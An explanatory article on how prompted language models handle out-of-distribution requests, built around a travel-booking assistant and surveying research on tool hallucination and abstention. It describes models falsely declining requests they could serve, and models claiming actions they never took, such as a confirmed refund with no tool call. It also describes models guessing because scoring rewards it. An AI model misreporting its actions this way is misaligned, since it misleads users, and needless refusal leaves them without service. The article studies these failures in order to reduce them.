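# Out-of-distribution requests to language models prompted with in-context examples

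## Requests that fall outside the examples in a prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to follow the words it has received. The result can be a sentence, a label or a line of code. Developers make one by pretraining, which means adjusting billions of numerical weights until the program predicts a very large body of text well. The text that someone then gives the finished model is the prompt.

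A builder can set such a model a new task without touching the weights, by writing a few worked examples into the prompt. Each in-context example pairs a request with the response the builder wants. The new request comes last, with its response missing, and the model continues the pattern. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give the procedure a formal shape. Write $C$ for the context, which holds an optional instruction and $k$ examples, $x$ for the new request, and $Y = \{y_1, \ldots, y_m\}$ for the candidate answers. The model scores every candidate, and the prediction is the one with the highest score:

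$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j \in Y} f(y_j, C, x)$$

The formula always returns the highest-scoring candidate in $Y$, so it can return "none of these" only if the builder included that option. A model that writes free text is not limited to a fixed list, so it can decline, but it can also name something that does not exist.

"Learning" slightly overstates what happens here. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the examples as a way to activate knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining, which is why a handful can be enough. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the builder trains the weights further on examples of the task, and it needs much more memory. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) put the minimum for fine-tuning all the weights of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model, at 152 GB of graphics memory. A method that trains only a small add-on still needed 16 GB, even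 with a shorter context. Many builders cannot access the weights because the provider offers the model only through an API. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) lists this restriction alongside shortages of computing power and labelled data. Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026), in *Prompting for the Unknown*, give much the same reasons for intent recognition, the task of working out what a customer wants from a short message.

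Builders also use examples to set the form of the output and the scope of the task. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, a guide for developers, recommends this, provided that clear instructions accompany the examples. Setting the scope this way causes problems because a set of correct examples shows what the task includes but leaves the reader, or the model, to infer where it ends.

### A travel assistant with six examples

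Grote and colleagues illustrate the problem with a travel agency, and the running example here is a slightly larger version of theirs. The assistant has only three functions, `book_flight`, `change_flight` and `pay_fee`, and its prompt contains two examples of each.

```
Turn the request into one function call.
Current booking: Lisbon, 3 May.

Book me a flight to Rome on 9 June  -> book_flight(city="Rome", date="9 June")
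Get me to Oslo on 2 July            -> book_flight(city="Oslo", date="2 July")
Change my flight to 5 May           -> change_flight(date="5 May")
Move my booking to 10 May           -> change_flight(date="10 May")
Pay the baggage fee                 -> pay_fee(type="baggage")
I want to settle the seat fee       -> pay_fee(type="seat")
```

The traveller's request goes underneath, and the application runs whatever call the model writes. Larger systems often choose new examples for each request. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails searches a store of known request types for those most similar to the incoming message. It puts these in the prompt that the model uses to identify the user's intent. The store then has the same role as the six lines here.

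Now three travellers write in.

| Request | Kind | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I go a day later?" | unfamiliar, supported | `change_flight(date="4 May")` |
| "Refund my cancelled flight" | near, unsupported | a decline |
| "Show my last bank statement" | far, unsupported | a decline |

All three requests are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they are unlike those the examples represent. A request is supported if the system can serve it correctly, and unsupported if the only correct output is to decline, which means telling the user that the system cannot do it. Whether a request is supported depends on what the system can do, not on how the request sounds. For example, "Show my last bank statement" would be routine for a bank's assistant.

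An unsupported request is near or far depending on how closely it resembles the supported ones in topic or wording. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a benchmark of decisions about when to call a function, gives an example of each. A question about tomorrow's weather is a far mismatch for a customer-service model, while a request for grades is a near mismatch for a model that can access a database of student records but not grades. The irrelevant functions in an established benchmark were often too obviously irrelevant, so Ross et al. had a model write questions that were related to a given function but that the function could not answer. Good scores on the older benchmark did not predict good scores on *When2Call*, partly because *When2Call* is a stricter test that also grades what the model does instead of making the call.

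### Wrong outputs

A hallucinated output is a label, call or answer that the system presents as valid even though neither the request nor the system's capabilities justify it. The refund request can produce several kinds of hallucinated output.

The model may choose a real function that does not fit the request. If a customer wants a refund, `change_flight(date="3 May")` tries to rebook them, and `pay_fee(type="refund")` tries to take a payment from them, though both calls have the right form. In a system that returns labels instead of calls, the same error appears as a confident but wrong label.

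The model may instead invent a function and write `refund_flight(city="Lisbon")`. The name is so similar to the three real ones that a reader has to check the list to notice. Papers on the subject usually call functions "tools", and many group this error with calling a real function that doesn't fit the request. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls both "tool type hallucination". *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) also defines tool hallucination as either fabricating a tool or misusing an irrelevant one. The difference matters a lot to a builder, because checking names against the list of functions catches an invented function but not a misused real one. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) sorts errors by the point at which a system could catch them, and argues that if the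 arguments of a misused function also fit, no check of names and argument types can reject the call. Such a call differs from a correct one only in that it isn't what the user intended.

Models invent function names far more often in some set-ups than in others. Iyer tested ten hosted models with prompts meant to provoke errors. When the prompt only described the functions and asked for a call in JSON, a plain-text data format, there were 34 calls to non-existent functions. When the API enforced the list of functions, there were 3, all from two small open-weight models. The travel assistant has only text in its prompt, so it is exposed to the errors seen in the first set-up. The counts come from one researcher's adversarial prompts, so they are better evidence of the difference between set-ups than of how often ordinary users would meet the problem.

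A model can also call the right function with invented arguments. If a traveller writes only "Change my flight", the model may make up a date. The system supports this request, but the request is incomplete, so the model should ask for the date. Ross and colleagues therefore distinguish four possible behaviours: calling a function, asking a follow-up question, admitting that the system cannot answer, and answering directly in prose.

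A direct answer is always wrong in their benchmark, because they kept only questions that require a tool, for example to read a database or fetch current information. An assistant makes this kind of error if it replies "Your refund of €180 will arrive within five days" without calling a tool. No money has moved, and the reply contains no call for a program to reject. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) has a category called "Missing Tool" for replies that refer to an action or capability that none of the available tools can supply. The category includes offers as well as claims, so it covers an assistant that asks "Would you like me to request the refund?" when it has no means of requesting one. *ToolHACE* studies replies that follow a successful call, so the error can come at the end of an otherwise correct answer. For example, the traveller pays the baggage fee, the payment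 goes through, and the confirmation ends with an offer the assistant cannot carry out.

These forms can occur together. In one test, Yin and colleagues used a prompt that offered no tools and a user request that needed one, such as the current time in a named place. The failure they looked for was the model making up both a function and its result. For the travel assistant, that would be a call to `refund_flight` followed by a confirmation number.

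The opposite error is the false decline, in which the assistant turns down a request it could have handled. For example, a traveller asks "Can I go a day later?" and the assistant replies "Sorry, I can only help with bookings, changes and fees." This error is easy to miss in a log because the reply describes the assistant accurately, so a reviewer has to recognise the request as a date change to notice the mistake. A false decline doesn't send a bad call to the booking system, but the traveller has to wait in a telephone queue for a change the assistant could have made in a second.

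### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

The term "out-of-distribution" comes from classifiers trained on labelled data. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) define it using $K$ known classes in the training data and one extra class at test time, class $K+1$, for everything new. A prompt has no such training set, so its in-context examples take that role. For the travel assistant, $K$ is three, and refunds and bank statements both fall in class four, however little they have in common. Grote and colleagues use the term in this sense when they call the bank statement out-of-distribution, and it has this meaning from here on.

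Other authors use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to mean unlike the model's pretraining data. By that standard, a request for a bank statement is presumably as ordinary as a request for a flight. Dong and colleagues write in their survey of safeguards that this definition is hard to apply because the training corpora are so large that it is difficult to say precisely what they leave out. They find the term more workable when it is tied to a particular application, where it can mean irrelevant to the main task.

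A request can be out of distribution in both senses when it involves something introduced after pretraining. Suppose the airline then adds a fare with an unfamiliar name, and a traveller asks to book a seat at that fare. The request is unlike the six examples, and the model also has less relevant pretraining data to generalise from.

A separate literature covers questions that nobody could answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on such questions, and *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) lists unanswerable queries, ambiguous queries and gaps in the model's own knowledge as grounds for abstaining. For example, nobody can say for certain in March whether a traveller's flight on 3 May will leave on time. The traveller's bank can answer the bank statement request, but the assistant should decline to answer either question, so results on unanswerable questions are relevant to unsupported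 requests. This evidence is indirect, because a model could recognise every unanswerable question in a benchmark and still write `refund_flight` for an unsupported request.

The meaning of "unsupported" varies from paper to paper. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) usefully separates unsupported requests from underspecified and ambiguous ones. However, it uses "unsupported" only for inputs or outputs in a form that a text-based assistant cannot handle, so a refund request would not count.

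### Generalising and declining

The model should generalise to an OOD request if the system supports it, and decline if not. Lang and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between kinds of shift in the data. In a non-semantic shift, the style or domain changes but the meaning stays within the known classes, and developers want the model to handle the request. They want the system to detect a semantic shift, where the request belongs to an unknown class.

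A request's similarity to the examples does not determine which outcome is right. "Can I go a day later?" asks for a date change but shares no noun or verb with any of the six lines in the prompt, while "Refund my cancelled flight" is close to "Change my flight to 5 May" with a different verb. A filter that rejected the requests least like the examples could easily block the date change and accept the refund. Loosening the filter would allow the date change but also accept more refunds. Adding casually worded examples of `change_flight` should help with "a day later", but it might also make the model more likely to treat any message about an existing flight as a change.

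Experiments show the same tension. Grote and colleagues compared prompts that asked outright whether a request was an outlier with prompts that merely allowed the answer "unknown". The direct question caught more unknown requests but also mistakenly flagged more known ones. When Ross and colleagues added cases without a correct call to a model's fine-tuning data, the model handled such cases better but became somewhat too reluctant to make correct calls.

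Xu and colleagues rank a correct call above an "indecisive" action, such as going back to the user or looking for another tool, and rank that above a hallucinated call. Going back to the user is therefore second best for the date change, where a correct call exists, but it is the best the model can do for the refund, where none exists. The ranking doesn't specify how many false declines a builder should accept to prevent one hallucinated call, which depends on what the functions do, since a wrong `pay_fee` call, for example, costs someone money.

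It is also unclear how much task performance must be lost to reduce tool hallucination. Yin and colleagues reduced hallucination by fine-tuning, but task performance fell a good deal, and they called the loss unavoidable. That looks too strong, because when Ross and colleagues fine-tuned two models on pairs of better and worse replies, the smaller model lost some accuracy on ordinary calls and the larger lost none.

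## Why a model answers when it should decline

A travel assistant that receives "Refund my cancelled flight" could reply that it can't arrange refunds, and nothing in its prompt forbids this. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models so often write a function call instead. The model may infer from the examples that every request gets a call. The details of the request may happen to fit a function's arguments. Training may have rewarded guessing. Information that it should decline may also be present in the model but have too little effect on what it writes. A single wrong call could have several of these causes, but they suggest different remedies.

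### The task that the examples imply

The best-known theory of in-context learning treats it as a kind of inference about documents. A model can better predict the next word of a biography if it has inferred that the text is a biography. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this hidden property of a document its concept, and argues that a model that learns to infer concepts in pretraining will do the same with a prompt. In the paper's example, the prompt for GPT-3 is "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". This is an odd document, because biographies don't normally jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. But the lines share a concept (name, then nationality), and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

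In symbols, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The first factor is the probability of an output given the concept and the prompt, and the second is the probability of the concept given the prompt. Each new example shifts weight towards the concepts under which it is likely, so with enough examples one concept can dominate. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens for an idealised model and a simple statistical family of documents, if the prompt's concept belongs to the pretraining family and differs enough from the others.

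An illustration with invented numbers shows how this could suppress declining. Suppose the model considers only two rules. Under rule A, the assistant answers 99% of requests and declines 1%. Under rule B, it answers 80% and declines 20%. The two rules start out equally probable, and the prompt contains ten examples, all answered. The odds of A against B are then

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.80}\right)^{10} \approx 8.4$$

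Now replace one of the ten with a declined request:

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.80}\right)^{9} \times \frac{0.01}{0.20} \approx 0.34$$

Nine answers and one decline give odds of about 2.9 to 1 in favour of rule B, because a decline is twenty times as likely under B as under A, while each answer is only about 1.24 times as likely under A as under B. The probability that the model declines the next request, averaged over the two rules, is 3% in the first case and 15% in the second. The travel assistant's six examples all end in a call, which gives odds of 3.6 to 1 in favour of rule A.

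The calculation ignores the content of the next request, which ought to matter most, and gives the two rules equal starting odds. A chat model has had plenty of training in declining, and if it began at 10 to 1 in favour of B, ten answered examples would not quite cancel that. The most doubtful assumption is that the examples are a random sample of what users ask. Builders normally pick examples to show how the functions work, so the absence of refunds from the list is no evidence that nobody asks for them. A reasoner who allowed for this would not move towards rule A at all. The calculation therefore describes a model that treats the examples as a random sample, and whether real models do so has to be tested.

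Some evidence suggests that language models update roughly as the theory requires. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) put the results of biased coin flips in the prompt and examined what the models predicted next. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and their errors came mainly from a poor starting belief about the coin rather than a faulty update. The flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. If this carries over, six examples in which the assistant never declines could outweigh an instruction to decline unsupported requests. Coin flips are very different from customer messages, though, and most of the earlier support for the Bayesian account came from toy domains. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to practical, large-scale settings.

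### What small transformers do with new tasks

If in-context learning selects among tasks a model already knows, the model should do badly when the examples show a new kind of task. This is hard to test on a commercial model because few people know what its training data contained. Several groups have instead trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on mathematical functions.

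In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the GPT-2 design from scratch, each on one family of functions: linear, quadratic, or those computed by a small neural network. Each prompt then gave up to 100 input-output pairs, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. A network's error fell almost to zero when the pairs came from the family it had trained on, but when they came from another family, it behaved as though it were still fitting the kind of function it had trained on. For example, a network trained on linear functions and shown quadratic examples ended up with about the same error as an ordinary linear model fitted to those examples.

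A network trained on all three families did about as well on a new kind of function as the best single-family network. Wang and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that a model favours familiar functions that have low error on the examples and whose training inputs resemble those in the prompt. The rule "always write a call" makes no errors on the six travel examples, so a preference for low error does not lead the model to drop it.

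The experiments also included Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024. In one test, the examples paired a word with a related word spelled backwards, such as a country with its capital reversed. The model was more likely to reverse the country's name than to give the reversed capital, presumably because reversing a given word is a more familiar task. In another test, the model had to sort vectors into ten classes by a random rule it could learn only from the prompt, and it scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better on a version it could solve by finding the same vector earlier in the prompt and copying its label. A GPT-2 network trained specifically on the sorting task did well, so the task was learnable, but Llama-3-8B did not learn it from the prompt.

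Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* by varying the diversity of the training tasks. Each task was a linear function, which can be pictured as an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface. They trained transformers only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on arrows pointing anywhere. Transformers trained on a narrow range did well inside it and poorly outside it. Once the range reached about 120 degrees from the fixed direction, they did equally well everywhere, even on arrows pointing almost the opposite way. Adding noise to the data moved this transition to about 135 degrees, but making the network deeper or adding dimensions to the problem didn't move it.

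A perfect Bayesian reasoner that had seen only arrows within the training range would give zero probability to any arrow outside it, and could at best choose the nearest one inside. The transformers did better than that on the far side of the sphere, which is hard to explain on a strict Bayesian account. They must have learned something broader than the exact distribution of their training tasks. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would reproduce this behaviour. They also cite studies in which transformers failed under other kinds of shift, for example when the test arrows were at right angles to all the training arrows.

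Neither set of experiments directly tests whether a chat model will decline a refund request. The networks had to output a number or a vector, so they couldn't decline. The studies also changed the task, whereas an unsupported request is a new input to a task that the examples have already set. The results support only a fairly modest claim about chat models, that a few examples mostly select among behaviours that training has made available and that broad training makes more behaviours available. Declining is surely available to a current chat model, so the failure must lie in how the prompt and the request select a behaviour, which is easier to fix than a missing ability.

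### Details that fit the function's arguments

A model that can book flights but not cancel them should decline the request "Cancel my flight to Rome on 9 June". But the request contains a city and a date, which are the arguments `book_flight` takes, and a model that gives more weight to this match than to the verb will book a second flight. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this tendency structural alignment bias in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* One of their examples is a user who asks for a refund when the model's only tool transfers funds.

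Earlier tests had mostly paired each request with a function drawn at random. Such a function has the wrong purpose, but its arguments usually don't fit the request either, so a model can pass the test without checking the purpose. Liu and colleagues isolated the purpose by building families of functions that take identical arguments but do different things. For example, one function takes a title and a region and checks whether a game is on sale for the Nintendo Switch, and another does the same for the PlayStation. The model receives a question about a PlayStation game but only the Nintendo function. Their dataset, SABEval, contains 5,050 such cases built from 101 templates, and every call is an error because no case includes a valid function.

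Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and two 8-billion-parameter models that other developers had fine-tuned for function calling. With randomly paired functions, the worst model made a wrong call in 0.16% of cases. On SABEval, the rate of wrong calls ranged from 10.5% to 41.9%. When they added up to four more arguments to each function and matching details to each request, the rate rose for every model and reached 90.4% for the worst.

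To check that the fit was causing the errors, the researchers changed one argument at a time while leaving the function's purpose wrong. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on the version of the dataset with one extra argument.

| Change to the function | Wrong calls |
|---|---|
| None: every detail has a matching argument | 53.4% |
| Add an argument that the request doesn't fill | 46.2% |
| Remove an argument, leaving one detail unused | 26.1% |
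| Swap an argument for one that doesn't match | 23.2% |

The error rate fell far more when the request included a detail that fit none of the function's arguments than when the function had an argument that the request left empty. Word overlap could also explain this, so Liu and colleagues tested it by moving details from the arguments into the function's description. This made the function's text more similar to the request, yet Qwen3-8B made fewer wrong calls. Its error rate fell from 83.1% to 57.1% when four details were moved.

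A larger model did not help. Qwen3-32B made wrong calls in 62.2% of cases on the same version of the dataset. Reasoning before answering did help, reducing Qwen3-14B's rate of wrong calls from 50.8% to 29.2% on a small subset, but that rate is still high given the extra time and computation.

Liu and colleagues propose adjusting the model's attention weights, which control how much information passes from one part of the text to another. They found that some weights mattered for comparing the function's purpose with the user's goal, and others for matching details to arguments. In wrong calls, the purpose check was weaker and the matching was stronger. Scaling up the weights for the purpose check and scaling down those for matching cut wrong calls by 45.6 percentage points on average, on functions that weren't used to find the weights. An extra instruction to point out when no tool could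 be used cut them by only 11.2 points. Scaling the weights had a negligible effect on ordinary function calling on average, as Liu and colleagues say, although Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single calls dropped from 71% to 67%. Builders who have only API access can't make this change.

One of Liu and colleagues' side experiments is hard to reconcile with the two-rule illustration. They gave Qwen3-8B a complete worked example of a correct refusal, with the function definition, the request and the reply. By the arithmetic above, this should have made declining more likely, but wrong calls rose from 30.4% to 63.7%. When they explained the same lesson in a sentence, without the full definition, the rate hardly changed. They suggest that the complete example showed the model one more request whose details matched a function, and so strengthened the habit it was meant to correct. They tested only one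 randomly chosen example on one model, so the result doesn't show that refusal examples are generally harmful, only that a builder can't assume they help.

These results don't predict how large the effects would be in a live assistant. SABEval consists entirely of near unsupported requests built to match, and it offers one function at a time, so the model never has a better function to choose. The models tested are also small by current standards. Surface fit can't fully explain the wrong calls, since Qwen3-8B still made one in almost a quarter of cases after the fit was broken. Liu and colleagues did not establish whether the bias comes from pretraining or from later training in function calling.

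### Scoring that rewards guessing

A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question should guess if a wrong answer loses no points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models are in the same position, because developers tune them to do well on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining to answer.

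The arithmetic is short. Let $p$ be the model's probability of being right. Give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is $p - (1-p)c$, and answering beats declining when this is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for a wrong answer ($c = 0$), the model should answer however unsure it is. With $c = 1$ it should answer only above 50% confidence, and with $c = 3$ only above 75%. Suppose a traveller writes "Sort out my seat", and the model is 60% confident that this means `pay_fee(type="seat")`. The expected score for the call is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ when $c = 1$, so the model should make it. When $c = 3$, the expected score is $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$, so the model should decline or ask.

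Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse, picking a confidence threshold $t$ and then setting the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$. This gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (They print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks and stating the threshold in the instructions, so that the penalty for a mistake is explicit. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

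They also argue that errors arise in pretraining, before anyone scores the model on a benchmark. A model that reproduces the statistics of its training text will make some errors even if the text contains none, because producing valid statements is in a sense harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, they derive a rough lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This matters less to the travel assistant, whose three functions are in the prompt, and more to invented function arguments, such as a date the traveller never gave.

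Kalai and colleagues base the argument from scoring on a proof about what a test rewards and a survey of tests. They did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them, but other groups have run similar experiments. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong, until training rewarded admitting uncertainty as much as answering correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

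This argument doesn't fully cover unsupported requests, because the proof assumes that declining always scores zero. In a test such as *When2Call*, declining is the correct response to an unsupported request, so right-or-wrong scoring rewards it. Guessing improves a model's expected score on questions that have an answer the model may not know. The argument explains the refund only if a model that learns to guess on such questions also guesses on requests that the system can't serve. That seems likely, given how many tests contain only answerable questions, but the proof doesn't establish it.

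### Confidence and the number of examples

The break-even rule also requires a reliable estimate of $p$. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. According to Kalai and colleagues, pretraining pushes a model towards calibration and later training can undo it. They reproduce OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

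More examples can improve calibration on requests like those in the examples. In the coin-flip experiments, models' probabilities were biased at first and moved closer to the correct values as the prompt included more flips. For unsupported requests, more examples could make calibration worse. In the two-rule illustration, the probability of declining the next request is 10.5% with no examples, 3% after ten answered ones and 1.3% after twenty. If a fifth of real requests are unsupported, each correct example the builder adds moves that probability further below 20%.

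The regression experiments show a similar split in accuracy, but not in confidence. Error on familiar functions fell almost to zero as Wang and colleagues added examples, while error on unfamiliar functions settled at the level expected from fitting the wrong kind of function. A builder who checks confidence scores only on requests like those in the prompt could therefore find the scores excellent and still set a threshold that lets the refund through.

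### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model might also register that it should decline and answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues separated the tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from all the rest. They then subtracted the best score in the abstaining group, $z_{a^*}$, from the best score in the other group, $z_{c^*}$:

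$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering question $x$, and if it is negative, towards abstaining. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

The questions came from three datasets that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones. Some questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some were missing a document needed to work out the answer. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the higher $\Delta$ 81% of the time on average, against 50% for chance, so the models' internal states carried information about which questions they could answer. Even so, $\Delta$ was on the answering side for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The figure ranged from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters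 to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion.

Nguyen and colleagues then turned individual components of each model up and down to find those that affect the decision. A small share of components (median 5.2%) accounted for most of the effect. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer that had already built up. Multiplying the answering components by ten almost eliminated false abstentions, but multiplying the abstaining components by as much as a thousand left the wrong answers largely unchanged. Simply strengthening a model's tendency to abstain may therefore achieve little.

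A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models themselves at deciding whether to answer or abstain. This is the best evidence that some information gets lost on the way to the output. Earlier work that Nguyen and colleagues cite is consistent with this. Some studies detect unanswerable questions from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. Others trace hallucinations to circuits that recognise familiar names and sometimes misfire.

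The 81% figure describes how two groups of questions differ on average, so it doesn't show that the model "knew" in each of the 27% of cases. For any one question that the model wrongly answered, its internal state may have been as wrong as its output. The classifier also had an advantage because it learned from questions that people had already labelled as answerable or not. In addition, this evidence concerns unanswerable questions rather than unsupported requests. For unsupported requests, the closest evidence is the purpose check that Liu and colleagues found, which was also present in the model but was outweighed by the matching of details to arguments.

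### Which remedies each explanation favours

Each explanation recommends a different first step, and each would lose credibility if particular results came in.

| Explanation | Remedy it favours | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task inference | Add examples that end in a decline | Such examples make no difference across many models and formats |
| Surface fit | Change the arguments, or check the purpose before filling them | Unsupported requests with no matching details cause just as many wrong calls |
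| Training incentives | Reward declining during fine-tuning | Models trained to admit ignorance still call functions for unsupported requests |
| Unexpressed information | Read the model's internal state with a detector | Hidden states don't separate supported from unsupported requests |

The last two remedies usually require the model's weights, or a provider willing to train or expose them. Someone who can edit only the prompt and the functions is limited to the first two. For the travel assistant, surface fit suggests changing `pay_fee`. Its `type` argument accepts any text, so "refund" fits as well as "baggage" does. Restricting it to "baggage" and "seat" would leave no argument that accepts "refund", the condition that lowered errors most in the experiments on arguments. Liu and colleagues didn't test a restriction on values, so this is a guess from their results, but it is easy to try.

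Task inference and surface fit predict different effects from adding an example of declining to the prompt. A builder can test this on the actual system by writing several unsupported requests in a short and a detailed wording, such as "Cancel my flight" and "Cancel my flight to Rome on 9 June", and running them with and without that example. If the detailed wording produces many more wrong calls, surface fit is probably at work. If the added example reduces wrong calls for both wordings, the model had probably inferred from the original examples that the assistant never declines. If it reduces them only for the short wording, or increases them for the detailed one, the functions need revising before the examples do.

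## Drawing the boundary and building a test set

To find out whether a change to the travel assistant's prompt helps, a builder needs a set of requests, each with its correct output. The six examples don't show where the assistant's abilities end, so someone has to write down that boundary first.

### From a list of functions to a labelled set

The list of supported requests should come from the functions, because the examples show only part of what the functions do. `change_flight` takes only a date, so the assistant can't switch a booking from Lisbon to Milan, though neither example rules this out. If the airline refuses date changes on the day of departure, the list should include that rule too, because the system can't serve every request that fits a function.

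The next step is to list the unsupported requests that are closest to the supported ones. A simple method is to take each supported function and change the action, the object or one detail. The test set also needs a separate group of supported requests that are unlike the examples. Colleagues who haven't seen the examples are a good source of these.

| Function | Near, unsupported | Unfamiliar, supported |
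|---|---|---|
| `book_flight` | "Book me a hotel in Rome for 9 June" | "Rome, 9 June, just me" |
| `change_flight` | "Change my flight to Milan" | "Can I go a day later?" |
| `pay_fee` | "Refund my seat fee" | "I've got a suitcase, take the money now" |

Without the last column, a filter that blocked every unusual sentence would score very well. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) tested unfamiliar wording by thinning out the training examples instead. When two examples for an intent meant much the same, they kept only one, then measured how much accuracy on supported requests fell. A builder can do this with a prompt by removing one of the two examples for each function.

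Two people should then label every request independently, before they see what the model does with it. For each of the three chatbots that Arora and colleagues studied, annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of messages. A major reason was unclear definitions of the intents, so a disagreement often points to a gap in the list of supported requests. Raw agreement can also overstate how consistent the labellers are. If each of them marks 85% of requests as supported at random, they will agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and rescaling so that 1 is perfect agreement. In this example, 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.61.

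Some requests will remain disputed. "I can't fly on 3 May after all" could be a cancellation or a date change with the new date missing, and a traveller would probably accept either a clarifying question or a decline. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) replaced any question that three annotators did not all accept as supported. This gives clean labels but removes the requests closest to the boundary, where false declines are most likely. It seems better to keep disputed requests in a separate group and record every acceptable response.

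Finally, the builder divides the requests into a development set, for trying out prompts and thresholds, and a final set that stays untouched until those are chosen. Similar requests should go in the same set. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes the CLINC150 dataset, which keeps all of each crowd worker's supported queries in the same set because one person's queries tend to resemble each other. Requests in the final set must also stay out of the prompt and any store from which the system retrieves examples.

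### Where unsupported requests come from

The easiest way to get unsupported requests is to remove some intents from what the system knows and use their requests from an existing dataset. BANKING77, from Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, suits this well because its 13,083 customer queries all concern banking and its 77 intents are finely divided. It has no unsupported requests of its own, so Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, made some by holding out 27 intents at random. Since the choice of intents affects the difficulty, *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) repeats each experiment five times, using 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents.

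To hold out an intent from a prompted model, the builder deletes its label and its examples. If the builder deletes `pay_fee` and its two lines, "Pay the baggage fee" becomes a near unsupported request, but the test then concerns a smaller assistant than the one travellers will use. Some BANKING77 intents also overlap, so a model that files a held-out request under a neighbouring intent may not be clearly wrong. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) estimated that over 1,400 of the 10,003 training queries, or 14%, may be mislabelled. BANKING77 can still show whether a prompt handles fine distinctions within one subject, but small differences in score between two prompts could come from the labels.

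For *HINT3*, Arora and colleagues built a test set from real logs, using the first messages that users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. One chatbot sold mattresses, one sold fitness supplements and one served an online gaming site. Experts wrote the training examples separately, much as a developer writes examples for a prompt, so *HINT3* tests whether such examples prepare a system for real traffic. It can't test later turns of a conversation, and its boundary between supported and unsupported requests reflects the systems of 2020. Arora and colleagues marked all messages in mixed languages or non-Latin scripts as unsupported, even those that asked for something the chatbot offered. A current language model could answer many of those correctly and be marked wrong.

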